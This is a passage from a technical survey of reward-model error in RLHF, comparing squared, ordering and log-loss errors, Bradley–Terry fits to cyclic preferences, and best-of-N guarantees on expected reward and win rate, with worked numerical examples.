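- otherwise returns a mediocre response, with a true reward spread evenly between 0 and ε/2.

The reward model adds ε or −ε to each true reward, depending on a coin flip, so every reward is wrong by ε and the squared error is ε².

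Now draw two responses. Both are mediocre with probability (1 − p)². Half the time their coin flips differ, which shifts the gap by 2ε in one direction or the other. The true gap is at most ε/2, so the coins alone decide which response the model ranks higher, and they choose wrongly half the time. Therefore

ordering error ≥ (1 − p)² × ½ × ½ = (1 − p)²/4.

This doesn't depend on ε. As ε goes to zero the squared error vanishes, but the ordering error stays where it was.

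With p = 0.1, the ordering error is at least 20.25%. If R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the other usual measures still look good. The squared error is 0.0001, while the true rewards have a standard deviation of about 3, so the reward model accounts for all but about 0.001% of their variance. The construction includes H to rule out the objection that the error is small only because all the rewards are small. The squared gap error is 0.0002, so the excess log-loss is at most 0.000025 nats. Label accuracy is less than 0.02 percentage points below the noise ceiling.

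The example also works without coin flips, for a model that gives the same response the same score each time, as real reward models do. Suppose the model scores H correctly and gives each mediocre response a reward of ε/2 minus its true reward. No reward is wrong by more than ε/2, yet the model ranks every pair of mediocre responses backwards. With p = 0.1, these pairs make up 81% of all pairs.

### A bound on probabilities

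In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward and predicted scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. They state in Lemma 1 that a small squared error in the rewards "automatically" bounds the expected pairwise preference error, which might seem to contradict the claim that small reward error does not imply correct ordering.

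The lemma defines that error as the difference between two probabilities. With p and q again the true and fitted probabilities that y wins, it amounts to

E|q − p| ≤ ¼ × √(2 × squared error of single rewards).

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. (The √2 requires that the errors on the two responses don't tend to have opposite signs. If the model overrates one response by as much as it underrates the other, the factor has to be 2.)

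In the example with coin flips, the right-hand side is 0.0035, so the fitted probabilities are off by at most 0.35 percentage points on average, yet the model still misranks a fifth of the pairs. For a pair with a true gap of 0.002 and a fitted gap of −0.018, the probability changes only from 50.05% to 49.55%, but it crosses 50%, which reverses the order. The two lemmas are compatible because a bound on the probabilities guarantees the correct order only for pairs whose true probability is further from 50% than the error.

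With Gemma 2B as the base model and 400,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the average accuracy of the Bradley–Terry output on RewardBench from 68.2% to 72.8%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues take this as support for their theorem that joint training lowers the squared error. But accuracy can rise without any fall in squared error, and the jointly trained model also learned from attribute scores that the baseline did not have.

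Their Theorem 1 has a similar gap. It gives a lower bound on a response's average attribute score, and this bound rises with the response's Bradley–Terry reward. If response A has a higher Bradley–Terry reward than response B, A has the higher lower bound, but B may still have the higher average attribute score.

### When small gap errors protect the order

Lemma 3 works because most pairs are nearly tied. Pukdee and colleagues start from the observation that a pair keeps its order if its gap error is smaller than its margin. (Their Lemma 6.5 also allows the two to be equal, but then the fitted gap can be exactly zero, which is a tie. The slip doesn't affect their theorem.)

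Choose any threshold k > 0. A misranked pair either has a margin below k, or has a margin of at least k and a gap error at least as large. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with a gap error of k or more is at most the squared gap error divided by k². So

ordering error ≤ P(margin below k) + (squared gap error) / k²,

with all three quantities measured on the same distribution of pairs. Raising k shrinks the second term but counts more pairs as close.

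Suppose the true gaps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the squared gap error is 0.01, so a typical gap is wrong by 0.1. With k = 0.3, 23.6% of pairs have margins below k, and the second term is 0.01/0.09 = 11.1%. The model therefore misranks at most 34.7% of pairs. If every margin were at least 1, a model with the same squared gap error would misrank at most 1% of pairs.

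The table gives the bound at the best k for normal gaps and two values for comparison. The worst case occurs when all of the model's error goes into flipping the closest pairs, because flipping a pair requires a gap error at least as large as its margin. The last column assumes the gap errors are normal noise unrelated to the true gaps.

| Squared gap error | Margin bound | Actual worst case | Unrelated noise |
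|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 55% | 9.7% |
| 0.01 | 34.7% | 26.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.001 | 16.2% | 12.4% | 1.0% |

The bound is fairly close to the worst case, but the worst case is much worse than what ordinary noise produces. The bound also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes roughly an eightfold cut in the squared gap error.

In the example from Lemma 3, the bound is uninformative at every k. More than 80% of pairs have margins below 0.005, and if k is smaller than 0.005, the second term is above 1.

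### Adding coverage to the bound

A developer usually wants the order on pairs that differ from the training data. Pukdee and colleagues' Theorem 6.8 combines the margin bound with their bound on squared gap error, which depends on connectivity, the worst-case measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test responses. With high probability, and for every k > 0,

order accuracy on Q ≥ P(margin at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

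where Q is the test distribution, D is a constant, and "complexity" collects the terms for the size of the class of reward functions, the number of comparisons and the flatness of the sigmoid.

The theorem has the same large constants as the bound it builds on. For rewards between −1 and 1, 100,000 comparisons and good connectivity, that bound limits the squared gap error only to 5.9. Margins cannot exceed 2 for these rewards, so the subtracted term is at least 5.9/4 and the guaranteed accuracy is below zero. Even if every margin were at least 1, guaranteeing 90% accuracy would take about 350 million comparisons.

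There is also something odd about how the theorem treats large margins. Wide gaps should make ranking easier, because annotators rarely get such pairs wrong. But the theorem first bounds the gap errors, and those are hard to estimate when gaps are wide. For compared pairs one can skip that step. A misranked pair with a margin of at least k adds at least log 2 − H(σ(k)) to the excess log-loss, so

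ordering error ≤ P(margin below k) + (excess log-loss) / (log 2 − H(σ(k))).

Suppose the excess log-loss is 0.005 nats. If every true gap is ±3 and no fitted gap is larger in magnitude, the direct bound on the share of misordered pairs is 1.0%, while bounding the gap error first gives 2.5%. If the gaps are ±10, the direct bound falls to 0.7%, while the bound through gap error rises to 220%. Bounding the gap error is useful only because connectivity is defined in terms of squared gaps, so the step is needed to extend the theorem to pairs outside the data.

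### The rank-normalisation experiment

To test whether larger margins help, Pukdee and colleagues reused their artificial data with 16 items, where the reward is a similarity between network outputs. They trained networks on comparisons generated from this reward, and others on comparisons from a rank-normalised version. For each prompt, they sorted the 16 responses by true reward and gave the response with rank i (1 for the worst) a new reward of

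−1 + 2i/16.

The order stays the same, but neighbouring responses are now always 0.125 apart. The labels are still very noisy, since the better of two neighbours wins only 53.1% of the time.

Networks trained on the rank-normalised reward ranked more pairs correctly. The advantage was largest on the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, as the theory predicts, and it narrowed as the number of comparisons grew. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the narrowing to estimation error, which falls with more data until even small margins are enough for correct ranking.

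Another contributing cause may be that the network can represent the original reward exactly, but probably not the rank-normalised one. Its similarity score stays the same when prompt and response swap places, but ranks can change, because y may be the best match for x without x being the best match for y. This limitation would matter most with plenty of data, so the experiment may understate the benefit of larger margins in that case.

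### Changing the margins with best-of-N data

Developers never see the true reward, so they can't rank-normalise human annotators' preferences, but they can change how they build the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same three researchers, studies data in which an error-free judge picks the best of N responses and the developer pairs it with a separate random response. The target of a Bradley–Terry fit to such data is the log of the ratio between a response's probability of being the best of N and its probability of being a single draw, rather than the true reward.

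If a response is rare and beats a share F of the responses in the pool, that ratio is about N × F^(N−1). The target gap between two rare responses is therefore about

(N − 1) × log(F / F′),

where F′ is the share that the second response beats. With N = 4, the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and the median response is 1.8. With N = 16 it is 8.8. The target always has the same order as the true reward, and its margins grow roughly in proportion to N. They also grow with the share of the pool that lies between the two responses, which is why adding mediocre responses helped with safety comparisons.

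Best-of-N data therefore produces a training target similar to the one in Lemma 2, with the right order but different gaps from the true reward. The responses from Lemma 3 are an example. With N = 4 and p = 0.1, the best and median mediocre responses have true rewards only 0.0025 apart, but their target gap is 2.1. The excellent response H has a true reward 10 higher than any mediocre response, but its target gap to the best of them is only 0.17. A reward model that learned this target perfectly would be ideal for ranking but would mislead reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty.

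A larger N also has a drawback for ranking. The comparisons concentrate on the top responses, which lowers connectivity, sometimes exponentially in N. The paper's accuracy bound has the same form as Theorem 6.8, with an error term proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity). According to the paper, a large N suits a developer with few labels, and a small N suits a developer with many.

On artificial data, larger N did better with few comparisons, but N = 2 matched or beat larger values from 8,192 comparisons onwards. At 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. There was no such reversal on UltraFeedback prompts, where the rejected response came from the same N candidates. There, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The first option needs a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses.

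### What a misranked pair costs

When a developer uses a reward model to choose between two responses, a misranked pair costs exactly its margin. The margin of a misranked pair is never larger than its gap error, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

average reward lost per choice ≤ √(ordering error × squared gap error).

In the example from Lemma 3, this is at most 0.0064, and the actual loss is about 0.0003, on a scale where the best response is worth 10. Small gap errors can leave the order badly wrong, but only among responses whose order hardly matters.

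Order accuracy ignores this, because it counts every misranked pair the same. On those responses, again with p = 0.1, the model with the coin flips has an order accuracy of about 80%. A second model ranks all the mediocre responses perfectly but puts H below them. It misranks only the pairs of H with a mediocre response, which make up 18% of the total, so its order accuracy is 82%.

When each model picks the best of 20 responses, the first returns H whenever H is among them, which happens 88% of the time, so its average reward is about 8.8. The second model has higher order accuracy but almost never returns H, so its average reward is close to zero.

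Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. Suppose each test pair comes from a different prompt, the true gaps are normal with standard deviation 1, and three models each misrank a tenth of the pairs.

| Pairs the model misranks | Order accuracy | Label accuracy | Average reward lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closest tenth | 90% | 67.2% | 0.006 |
| A random tenth | 90% | 64.0% | 0.080 |
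| The widest tenth | 90% | 59.9% | 0.206 |

A perfect model gains 0.399 per choice over picking at random. The first model loses less than 2% of that gain, and the third loses about half.

Label accuracy separates the three models although order accuracy doesn't, because noisy labels in effect give more weight to pairs with wider margins. Label accuracy loses this advantage when a strong reward model supplies labels without noise. But in that case the tester knows the strong model's rewards, and can report the average margin of the misranked pairs alongside the accuracy.

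## When no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences

Gap error is defined only if there is a true reward, and annotators' choices need not come from one. Excess log-loss and label accuracy are still defined, because they depend only on the fitted model and on the probability p, for each pair, that annotators prefer y to y′. If no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces p, minimising the log-loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' preferences. That model can misrank pairs even with unlimited data, and it depends on which pairs the developer collects.

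### When a matching reward exists

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards, so log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a matching reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses, such as A to B to C and back to A.

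Majority preferences that form a cycle always break this rule. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every annotator is consistent. One annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all pairs are equally common, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward. The best strict ranking agrees with only 55.6% of the labels, while a predictor that chooses separately for each pair could agree with 66.7%.

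The way a developer builds the pairs can also guarantee that a matching reward exists. Pukdee and colleagues prove that one exists if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. The reward is then the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the source of preferred responses to its probability under the source of rejected ones. This reward describes how the sources differ and may not reflect anyone's tastes. If a developer instead produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

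### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The excess log-loss is E_D[ KL(p ‖ q) ] for any source of labels, so training with unlimited data minimises this average over the possible rewards. Let q* be the preference probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model that attains the minimum. Pukdee and colleagues call this model a projection of the preferences, and its rewards take the place of the true reward.

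If the rewards can take any values, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward must be zero at the minimum. For every response y, this means that

Σ over opponents y′ of D(y, y′) × (q* − p) = 0,

where D(y, y′) is the share of comparisons between y and y′. In other words, the best model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong. It follows that the excess log-loss of any other Bradley–Terry model splits exactly into two parts:

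excess log-loss = E_D[ KL(p ‖ q*) ] + E_D[ KL(q* ‖ q) ].

The first part is a floor that no reward model can get below. The second is zero when the fitted gaps equal the projected ones, and the earlier conversions between log-loss and gap error apply to it, with the projected reward in place of the true one. (The split is also exact for rewards that are linear in fixed features, but generally not for a neural network that cannot represent every reward.)

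Pukdee and colleagues tested this on their artificial data with 16 items. They started from Bradley–Terry preferences and added loops, giving A extra wins over B, B over C and C over A, in equal number. Each response's total wins stayed the same, so the closest Bradley–Terry model still had the original rewards. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the rewards and the average error in the pairwise probabilities, in percentage points.

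| Comparisons | Reward error, original | Reward error, with loops | Probability error, original | Probability error, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

When the preferences contained loops, the reward error fell by 71% between the smallest and largest datasets, but the probability error fell by only 35%. The probability error was still falling slowly at the largest size, but it cannot reach zero, because the reward gaps approach a target that gives the wrong probabilities.

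### Three responses, worked by hand

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. The majority preferences give a consistent ranking of A, B, C, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits the percentages. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C, so annotators would have to prefer A to C 95.9% of the time rather than 55%.

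The closest Bradley–Terry model predicts the same total number of wins for each response as the data show. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 110 times in total, B 140 and C 50. If C's reward is set to 0, matching these totals gives A a reward of 0.89 and B a reward of 1.33.

| Pair | Annotators | Closest Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 39.1% |
| A beats C | 55% | 70.9% |
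| B beats C | 95% | 79.1% |

The model ranks B first and gives it a 61% chance of beating A. Its label accuracy is (45 + 95 + 55)/3 = 65.0%, while the order A, B, C would reach the noise ceiling of (55 + 95 + 55)/3 = 68.3%. More data would not help, because the fit already uses the exact preference probabilities.

The fit ranks B first because log-loss depends on the size of each majority. B beats C easily, which raises B's fitted reward, while A beats C only narrowly, which lowers A's. Together, these effects outweigh the direct comparison between A and B. The lowest log-loss is 0.595 nats for a model that ranks B first and 0.606 nats for one that gives A at least as high a reward as B, so a developer who chose between the two by log-loss would pick the less accurate one.

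The lowest log-loss any predictor can achieve is 0.525 nats, and every scalar reward exceeds it by at least 0.070 nats. The earlier bound on lost accuracy therefore allows this shortfall.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) prove in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* that finding the scores that disagree with the fewest labels is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no loss that is easy to minimise can always find them. They also show that any convex loss on score gaps, including the log-loss, can fail to find them even in favourable conditions, where A's lead over C is at least the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. (The example here is less favourable, with leads of 10, 10 and 90 percentage points.) One remedy they propose is to combine many judgements on the same query before fitting, but most preference datasets for language models have too few judgements per query to allow this.

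Xing suggests how such preferences could arise. In a similar example, A is the best response, but its advantages are hard to notice, so annotators choose it only slightly more often than B or C. B is obviously better than C. Most annotators choose the better response in every pair, yet the fitted reward ranks B above A.

### How sampling changes the fitted reward

The result also depends on how often annotators see each pair. Suppose A and B had equal rewards. The best common chance of beating C would be the average of 55% and 95%, or 75%. A would then win 5 points more often against B than the model predicts, and 20 points less often against C. If A–B pairs make up a share s of the data and the other two pairs split the rest equally, raising A above B lowers the loss only if

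5s > 20 × (1 − s)/2,

which means s > 2/3.

| Share of A–B pairs | Fitted chance that A beats B | Label accuracy below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 0 points |
| 33.3% | 39.1% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 45.8% | 5.0 points |
| 66.7% | 50.0% | (tie) |
| 80% | 52.4% | 0 points |
| 90% | 53.8% | 0 points |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row. In the first row, nobody compares A with B, so the comparisons form no closed loop and the model fits the data perfectly, with zero excess log-loss and accuracy at the ceiling. But it gives A a 6% chance of beating B, when A would win 55% of the time. Inferring an unmeasured reward gap from a chain of comparisons is sound when a true Bradley–Terry reward exists, but otherwise it can give the wrong answer however many labels the chain contains.

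Munos and colleagues prove a general version. If the best Bradley–Terry model for one sampling distribution fails to reproduce the preferences, some other distribution over the same responses gives different reward gaps. (Their theorem says that the gap on a particular misfitted pair changes, but the printed proof shows only that some gap changes.)

This theorem relies on a proposition that when both responses in each pair are independent draws from a policy, the best Bradley–Terry model gives every response the correct average win rate against that policy. A higher reward always means a higher fitted win rate, so the model ranks responses by how often they beat the policy. In the example, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.05 − 0.45c, where c is the probability that the policy generates C. The model therefore ranks A above B when c is less than 1/9.

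When developers alternate between training the policy and collecting new comparisons, the fitted order of A and B reverses as the policy learns to avoid C, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. The old reward model correctly ranked A and B by how well they did against the old policy's responses.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one annotators prefer. It can represent any preference probabilities, including circular ones, so sampling affects it only when data or model capacity is limited. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, that policy always returns A, which beats both alternatives. In the circular example with three annotators, it returns each response a third of the time.

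### How large the misfit is in practice

Xing tested the Bradley–Terry model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, weighted by votes. In simulations where a Bradley–Terry reward generated the votes, sampling noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008).

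So no single score per model explains the votes, but the misfit is small. After a rough correction for sampling noise, it is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, or 0.0009 nats, compared with 0.070 in the three-response example. By the earlier bound, the best scalar model would be at most about four points below the noise ceiling. The evidence for a misfit is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

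These votes compare whole language models across many prompts. Pooling the prompts can hide larger violations on individual prompts or create loops that no single prompt has. Checking for violations on one prompt would require many labels on the same few responses.

### Whether a true reward exists

Sriraman and Block call expected reward a "somewhat artificial construct". They argue that developers never observe a reward directly, and that if comparisons are the only evidence, it is unclear whether a true reward means anything beyond how it ranks responses. They therefore judge policies by win rate. Their analysis still assumes a true reward but uses only its ranking, and the response with the higher true reward always wins.

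In the three-response example, A is the best response if only the majority order counts, because it beats both rivals. If the actual frequencies count, B is better, because it wins 70% of its comparisons with the other two and A wins 55%. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether a 95% majority should count for more than a 55% one, which can't be decided from the order alone.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues the opposite, that alignment needs data on how much better one response is than another. Its main theorem states that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferable of the available models. In its example, one model does better on a medical prompt where avoiding false statements is crucial. A list of wins and losses does not show that this prompt matters more than the others, so any trade-off the algorithm makes between prompts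 is arbitrary.

Such trade-offs matter even when a Bradley–Terry reward fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9. One policy always returns the middle response, for an average reward of 0.693. Another returns the best response a third of the time and the worst one otherwise, for a higher average of 0.732, but annotators prefer the first policy's response 50.5% of the time. If a developer could choose the best response every time, that policy would be best by both average reward and annotator preference. When something restricts the policy, such as a divergence penalty, the best policy by one criterion may not be the best by the other.

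Bradley–Terry gaps may not be the right reward magnitudes for reinforcement learning, even though there is a strong case for using magnitudes when rewards are added up across prompts and weighed against divergence. A gap measures how reliably annotators choose one response over the other. If 90% of them prefer a neater layout, the gap is 2.2. If only 60% notice a dangerous medical error and choose the other response, the gap is 0.4, so training on these rewards will give the layout more weight.

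Xing expresses this problem as

log-odds = default + attention × reward difference,

where "default" covers influences such as the order in which the responses appear. Labels reveal only the total. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good or that the difference is hard to see, and more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two.

Response times are easy to record and might provide some of the information about the size of a preference that individual labels lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds varied sixfold between people. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size. However,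 judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, and a slow choice between two answers may just mean that they were long.

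## What each kind of error guarantees about the optimised policy

A reward model with a small squared reward error predicts a policy's expected reward well, as long as the policy stays fairly close to the reference policy. A small ordering error guarantees good predictions of the policy's win rate under a similar condition, but it does not guarantee good predictions of expected reward. If training includes a divergence penalty, the final policy also depends on the scale of the rewards, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. These results assume a true reward exists, and they apply to the final policy, whatever method produced it.

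### Expected reward

Fix a prompt. For a policy π, let V(π) be the average true reward of its responses and V̂(π) their average fitted reward. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the density ratio, which is how many times likelier y is under π than under the reference policy, and let d(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward error. Then

V̂(π) − V(π) = E_ref[ w(y) d(y) ],

where E_ref is an average over responses from the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

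|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) × √(E_ref[d²]) = √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square reward error.

Here χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence. It is zero for the reference policy and grows quickly when a policy favours rare responses. For best-of-N without ties, 1 + χ² is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. The error can grow by the square root of this, which is a factor of 2.9 at N = 16 and 7.1 at N = 100.

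The bound is sometimes exact. Suppose the reference policy returns one response 1% of the time, and the reward model overrates it by 5 and scores every other response correctly. The root-mean-square error is 0.5. A policy that always returns this response has √(1 + χ²) = 10, so the bound is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is the actual error.

The root-mean-square error depends on the arbitrary constant in the rewards. A developer can avoid this by asking only how much a policy improves on the reference policy. The error in the estimated improvement is E_ref[(w − 1)d], which is at most

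√(χ²/2) × root-mean-square gap error,

with the gap error measured on independent pairs of responses from the reference policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds a policy's shortfall using a coverage factor of the same form. This version also connects to the log-loss. If no gap exceeds 2 and the excess log-loss is 0.005 nats, the estimated improvement from best-of-16 is wrong by at most 0.59.

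In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove the √(1 + χ²) bound for prompts and responses together. They call this error "reward shift", because the reward model learns from one distribution and the policy produces another. The bound also holds when the objective includes a divergence penalty, since the penalty is the same under the true and fitted rewards and cancels in the difference between the two objectives.

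In their next lemma, Tang and colleagues split the coverage factor into a prompt factor and a response factor, which are multiplied together. If a certain kind of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of those in use, and the mix is otherwise the same, the prompt factor is 1.35. They also bound the error from testing a policy on a limited number of prompts and responses. More testing against the same reward model reduces this sampling error but doesn't change the reward shift.

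### Best-of-N when the squared error is small

A developer wants to know how far the chosen policy π̂ falls short of some good policy π*. The shortfall is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

If π̂ has at least as high an average fitted reward as π*, the middle bracket is at most zero. The value bound limits the other two brackets, but this requires both policies to stay close to the reference policy. Otherwise, π̂ could have a high fitted reward because it produces responses whose reward the model overestimates.

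*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards between 0 and R and a root-mean-square reward error of ε. It proves that no method of choosing among the reference policy's responses can guarantee a shortfall below about ¼ × ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is now computed for π*. The proof adds to the fitted reward an error proportional to (π* − π̂)/π_ref, which makes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality hold with equality.

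For best-of-N, they prove that, up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

R(1 + χ²) log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

Drawing more responses makes it more likely that they include a good one, which lowers the 1/N term, but also that they include a badly overrated one, which raises the √N term. Choosing N to balance the two terms gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N cannot do better in general. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.01, compared with the optimal 0.001.

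A three-response example based on one of their proofs shows the danger of a large N.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.89 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |

The root-mean-square reward error is only 0.05, but best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever it appears among the N draws. The average true reward rises from 0.65 at N = 10 to 0.90 at N = 35, then falls to 0.80 at N = 100 and 0.50 at N = 1,000.

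In this example, best-of-N still does well if N is chosen well. The ε^(2/3) rate comes from a harder case, in which π* has a moderate average density ratio but a very large maximum. Suppose the reference policy returns a response of level i with probability 3/4^i, and π* does so with probability 1/2^i up to level 20, with a constant density ratio above that. The average density ratio under π*, which equals 1 + χ², is 7.7, but the maximum is over a million. Best-of-N needs many draws to find the high levels, and each extra draw increases the risk of selecting an overrated response.

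If the maximum density ratio is moderate, best-of-N matches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. This happens when every response is either right or wrong, because the best policy can then choose among the correct responses in proportion to their reference probabilities, which gives them all the same density ratio.

For the harder case, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises χ² directly. It aims to return each response with probability proportional to

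π_ref(y) × max(r̂(y) − threshold, 0).

A response's density ratio therefore rises only linearly with its fitted reward. The algorithm reaches the optimal rate, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 samples from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because the researchers picked its best penalty weight but did not tune N for best-of-N. The tasks also had right-or-wrong answers, and for such tasks the theory predicts that the new algorithm has little advantage over a well-tuned best-of-N.

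### Win rate when the ordering error is small

Sriraman and Block measure win rate against the reference policy. The true win rate uses the true reward to decide which response wins, and the fitted win rate uses the fitted reward. Their Lemma 4 states that for any policy and any M ≥ 1,

|true win rate − fitted win rate| ≤ M × ordering error + E_ref[ max(w − M, 0) ].

The last term is the policy's excess mass, the amount by which a response's probability under the policy exceeds M times its reference probability, summed over all responses where it does. At M = 10, a policy that always returns a response with a reference probability of 1% has an excess mass of 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9.

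To prove the lemma, we draw y from the policy and y′ from the reference policy. The two win rates can differ only on pairs where the true and fitted rewards disagree about the winner. An average over y from the policy equals an average over y from the reference policy with weights w(y). We split each weight into a part of at most M and the excess over M. The first part contributes at most M times the ordering error to the difference in win rates. The second contributes at most the excess mass, because a disagreement on one pair counts for at most 1.

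Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its excess mass is zero at M = N. A smaller M can give a tighter bound. Suppose the ordering error is 1% and there are no ties. At N = 16 the fitted win rate is 94.1%, and with the best choice of M the lemma guarantees a true win rate of at least 79%. At N = 64 the fitted win rate rises to 98.5%, but the guaranteed minimum for the true win rate falls to 51%.

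To compare best-of-N with a good policy π*, Sriraman and Block introduce π*_M, the policy closest to π* that makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. They then split the shortfall in win rate into three differences:

- **True win rate of π* minus fitted win rate of π*_M.** Capping the density ratio costs at most the excess mass of π*, and Lemma 4 adds at most M × ordering error.
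- **Fitted win rate of π*_M minus fitted win rate of best-of-N.** One can imitate π*_M by going through N draws from the reference policy and accepting each with probability w/M, where w is the density ratio of π*_M. The imitation fails only if it accepts none of them, so it costs at most ½e^(−N/M) in win rate. Best-of-N picks the highest fitted reward from the same draws, so it does at least as well as the imitation.
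- **Fitted win rate of best-of-N minus its true win rate.** Lemma 4 with M = N limits this to N × ordering error.

Adding these gives

shortfall in win rate ≤ (M + N) × ordering error + excess mass of π* + ½e^(−N/M).

Suppose π* picks at random from the truly best tenth of responses, so its win rate is 95% and its excess mass is zero at M = 10. With an ordering error of 0.1% and N = 39, best-of-N falls at most 5.9 percentage points short of that win rate, so it wins at least 89% of the time. At N = 400, the guaranteed win rate is only 54%.

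Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound that matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal for win rate. The lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is only approximately true of a language model. Because too large an N can still do harm, they propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the N draws. The shortfall in win rate is then at most of order M × ordering error + excess mass + 1/N, which does not rise with N.

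Developers often measure win rate against a model other than the reference policy. If that model gives each response at most L times the probability the reference policy gives it, the ordering-error term in the best-of-N bound grows by a factor of L.

### Why the two papers disagree about best-of-N

Huang and colleagues call best-of-N suboptimal and Sriraman and Block call it optimal, but both can be right because the former measure average true reward and the latter measure win rate. In the three-response example, the model misranks only pairs of the best response with the overrated one, so the ordering error is 0.1%. Raising N from 35 to 1,000 cuts the average true reward from 0.90 to 0.50, but the win rate falls only from 93.1% to 89.8%. The win rate falls so little because the overrated response, though worth half as much as the best one, still beats the ordinary response, which the reference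 policy returns 89.5% of the time.

When true rewards are all 0 or 1, the two measures agree, because

win rate = ½ + ½ × [V(π) − V(π_ref)],

and both papers then find a well-tuned best-of-N nearly optimal. They also agree that too large an N can lower quality.

Sriraman and Block suggest that the suboptimality comes from the earlier paper's assumptions rather than from best-of-N itself. Their explanation is reasonable if only the ranking of responses matters. But if an overrated response can do serious harm, expected reward is the better measure, provided the true reward reflects that harm.

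Neither guarantee can replace the other. If all the true rewards lie within 0.001 of one another and the model ranks them in reverse order, best-of-16 wins only 5.9% of the time but loses less than 0.001 in reward.

Sriraman and Block's Proposition 3 covers the opposite case, in which the ordering error is tiny but the loss in expected reward is huge. Suppose the reward model gives the same high score to a tenth of the responses and zero to the rest, so its scores cannot help a selection method choose within the top tenth. Suppose also that the responses the method returns most often from that tenth, which make up 0.1% of all responses, have true reward zero. The rest of the top tenth has true reward X, and all other responses have true reward zero.

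The ordering error is just under 0.1%. A policy that returns only the valuable responses earns X, and its excess mass at M = 10 is 1%. The selection method falls short of that policy by at least 0.01X. Since X can be any size, the ordering error and the excess mass alone cannot bound the shortfall. If no reward could exceed 10, this construction would guarantee a shortfall of only 0.1. The construction is consistent with the bounds of Huang and colleagues, because the squared reward error grows with X.

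### The scale of the reward under a divergence penalty

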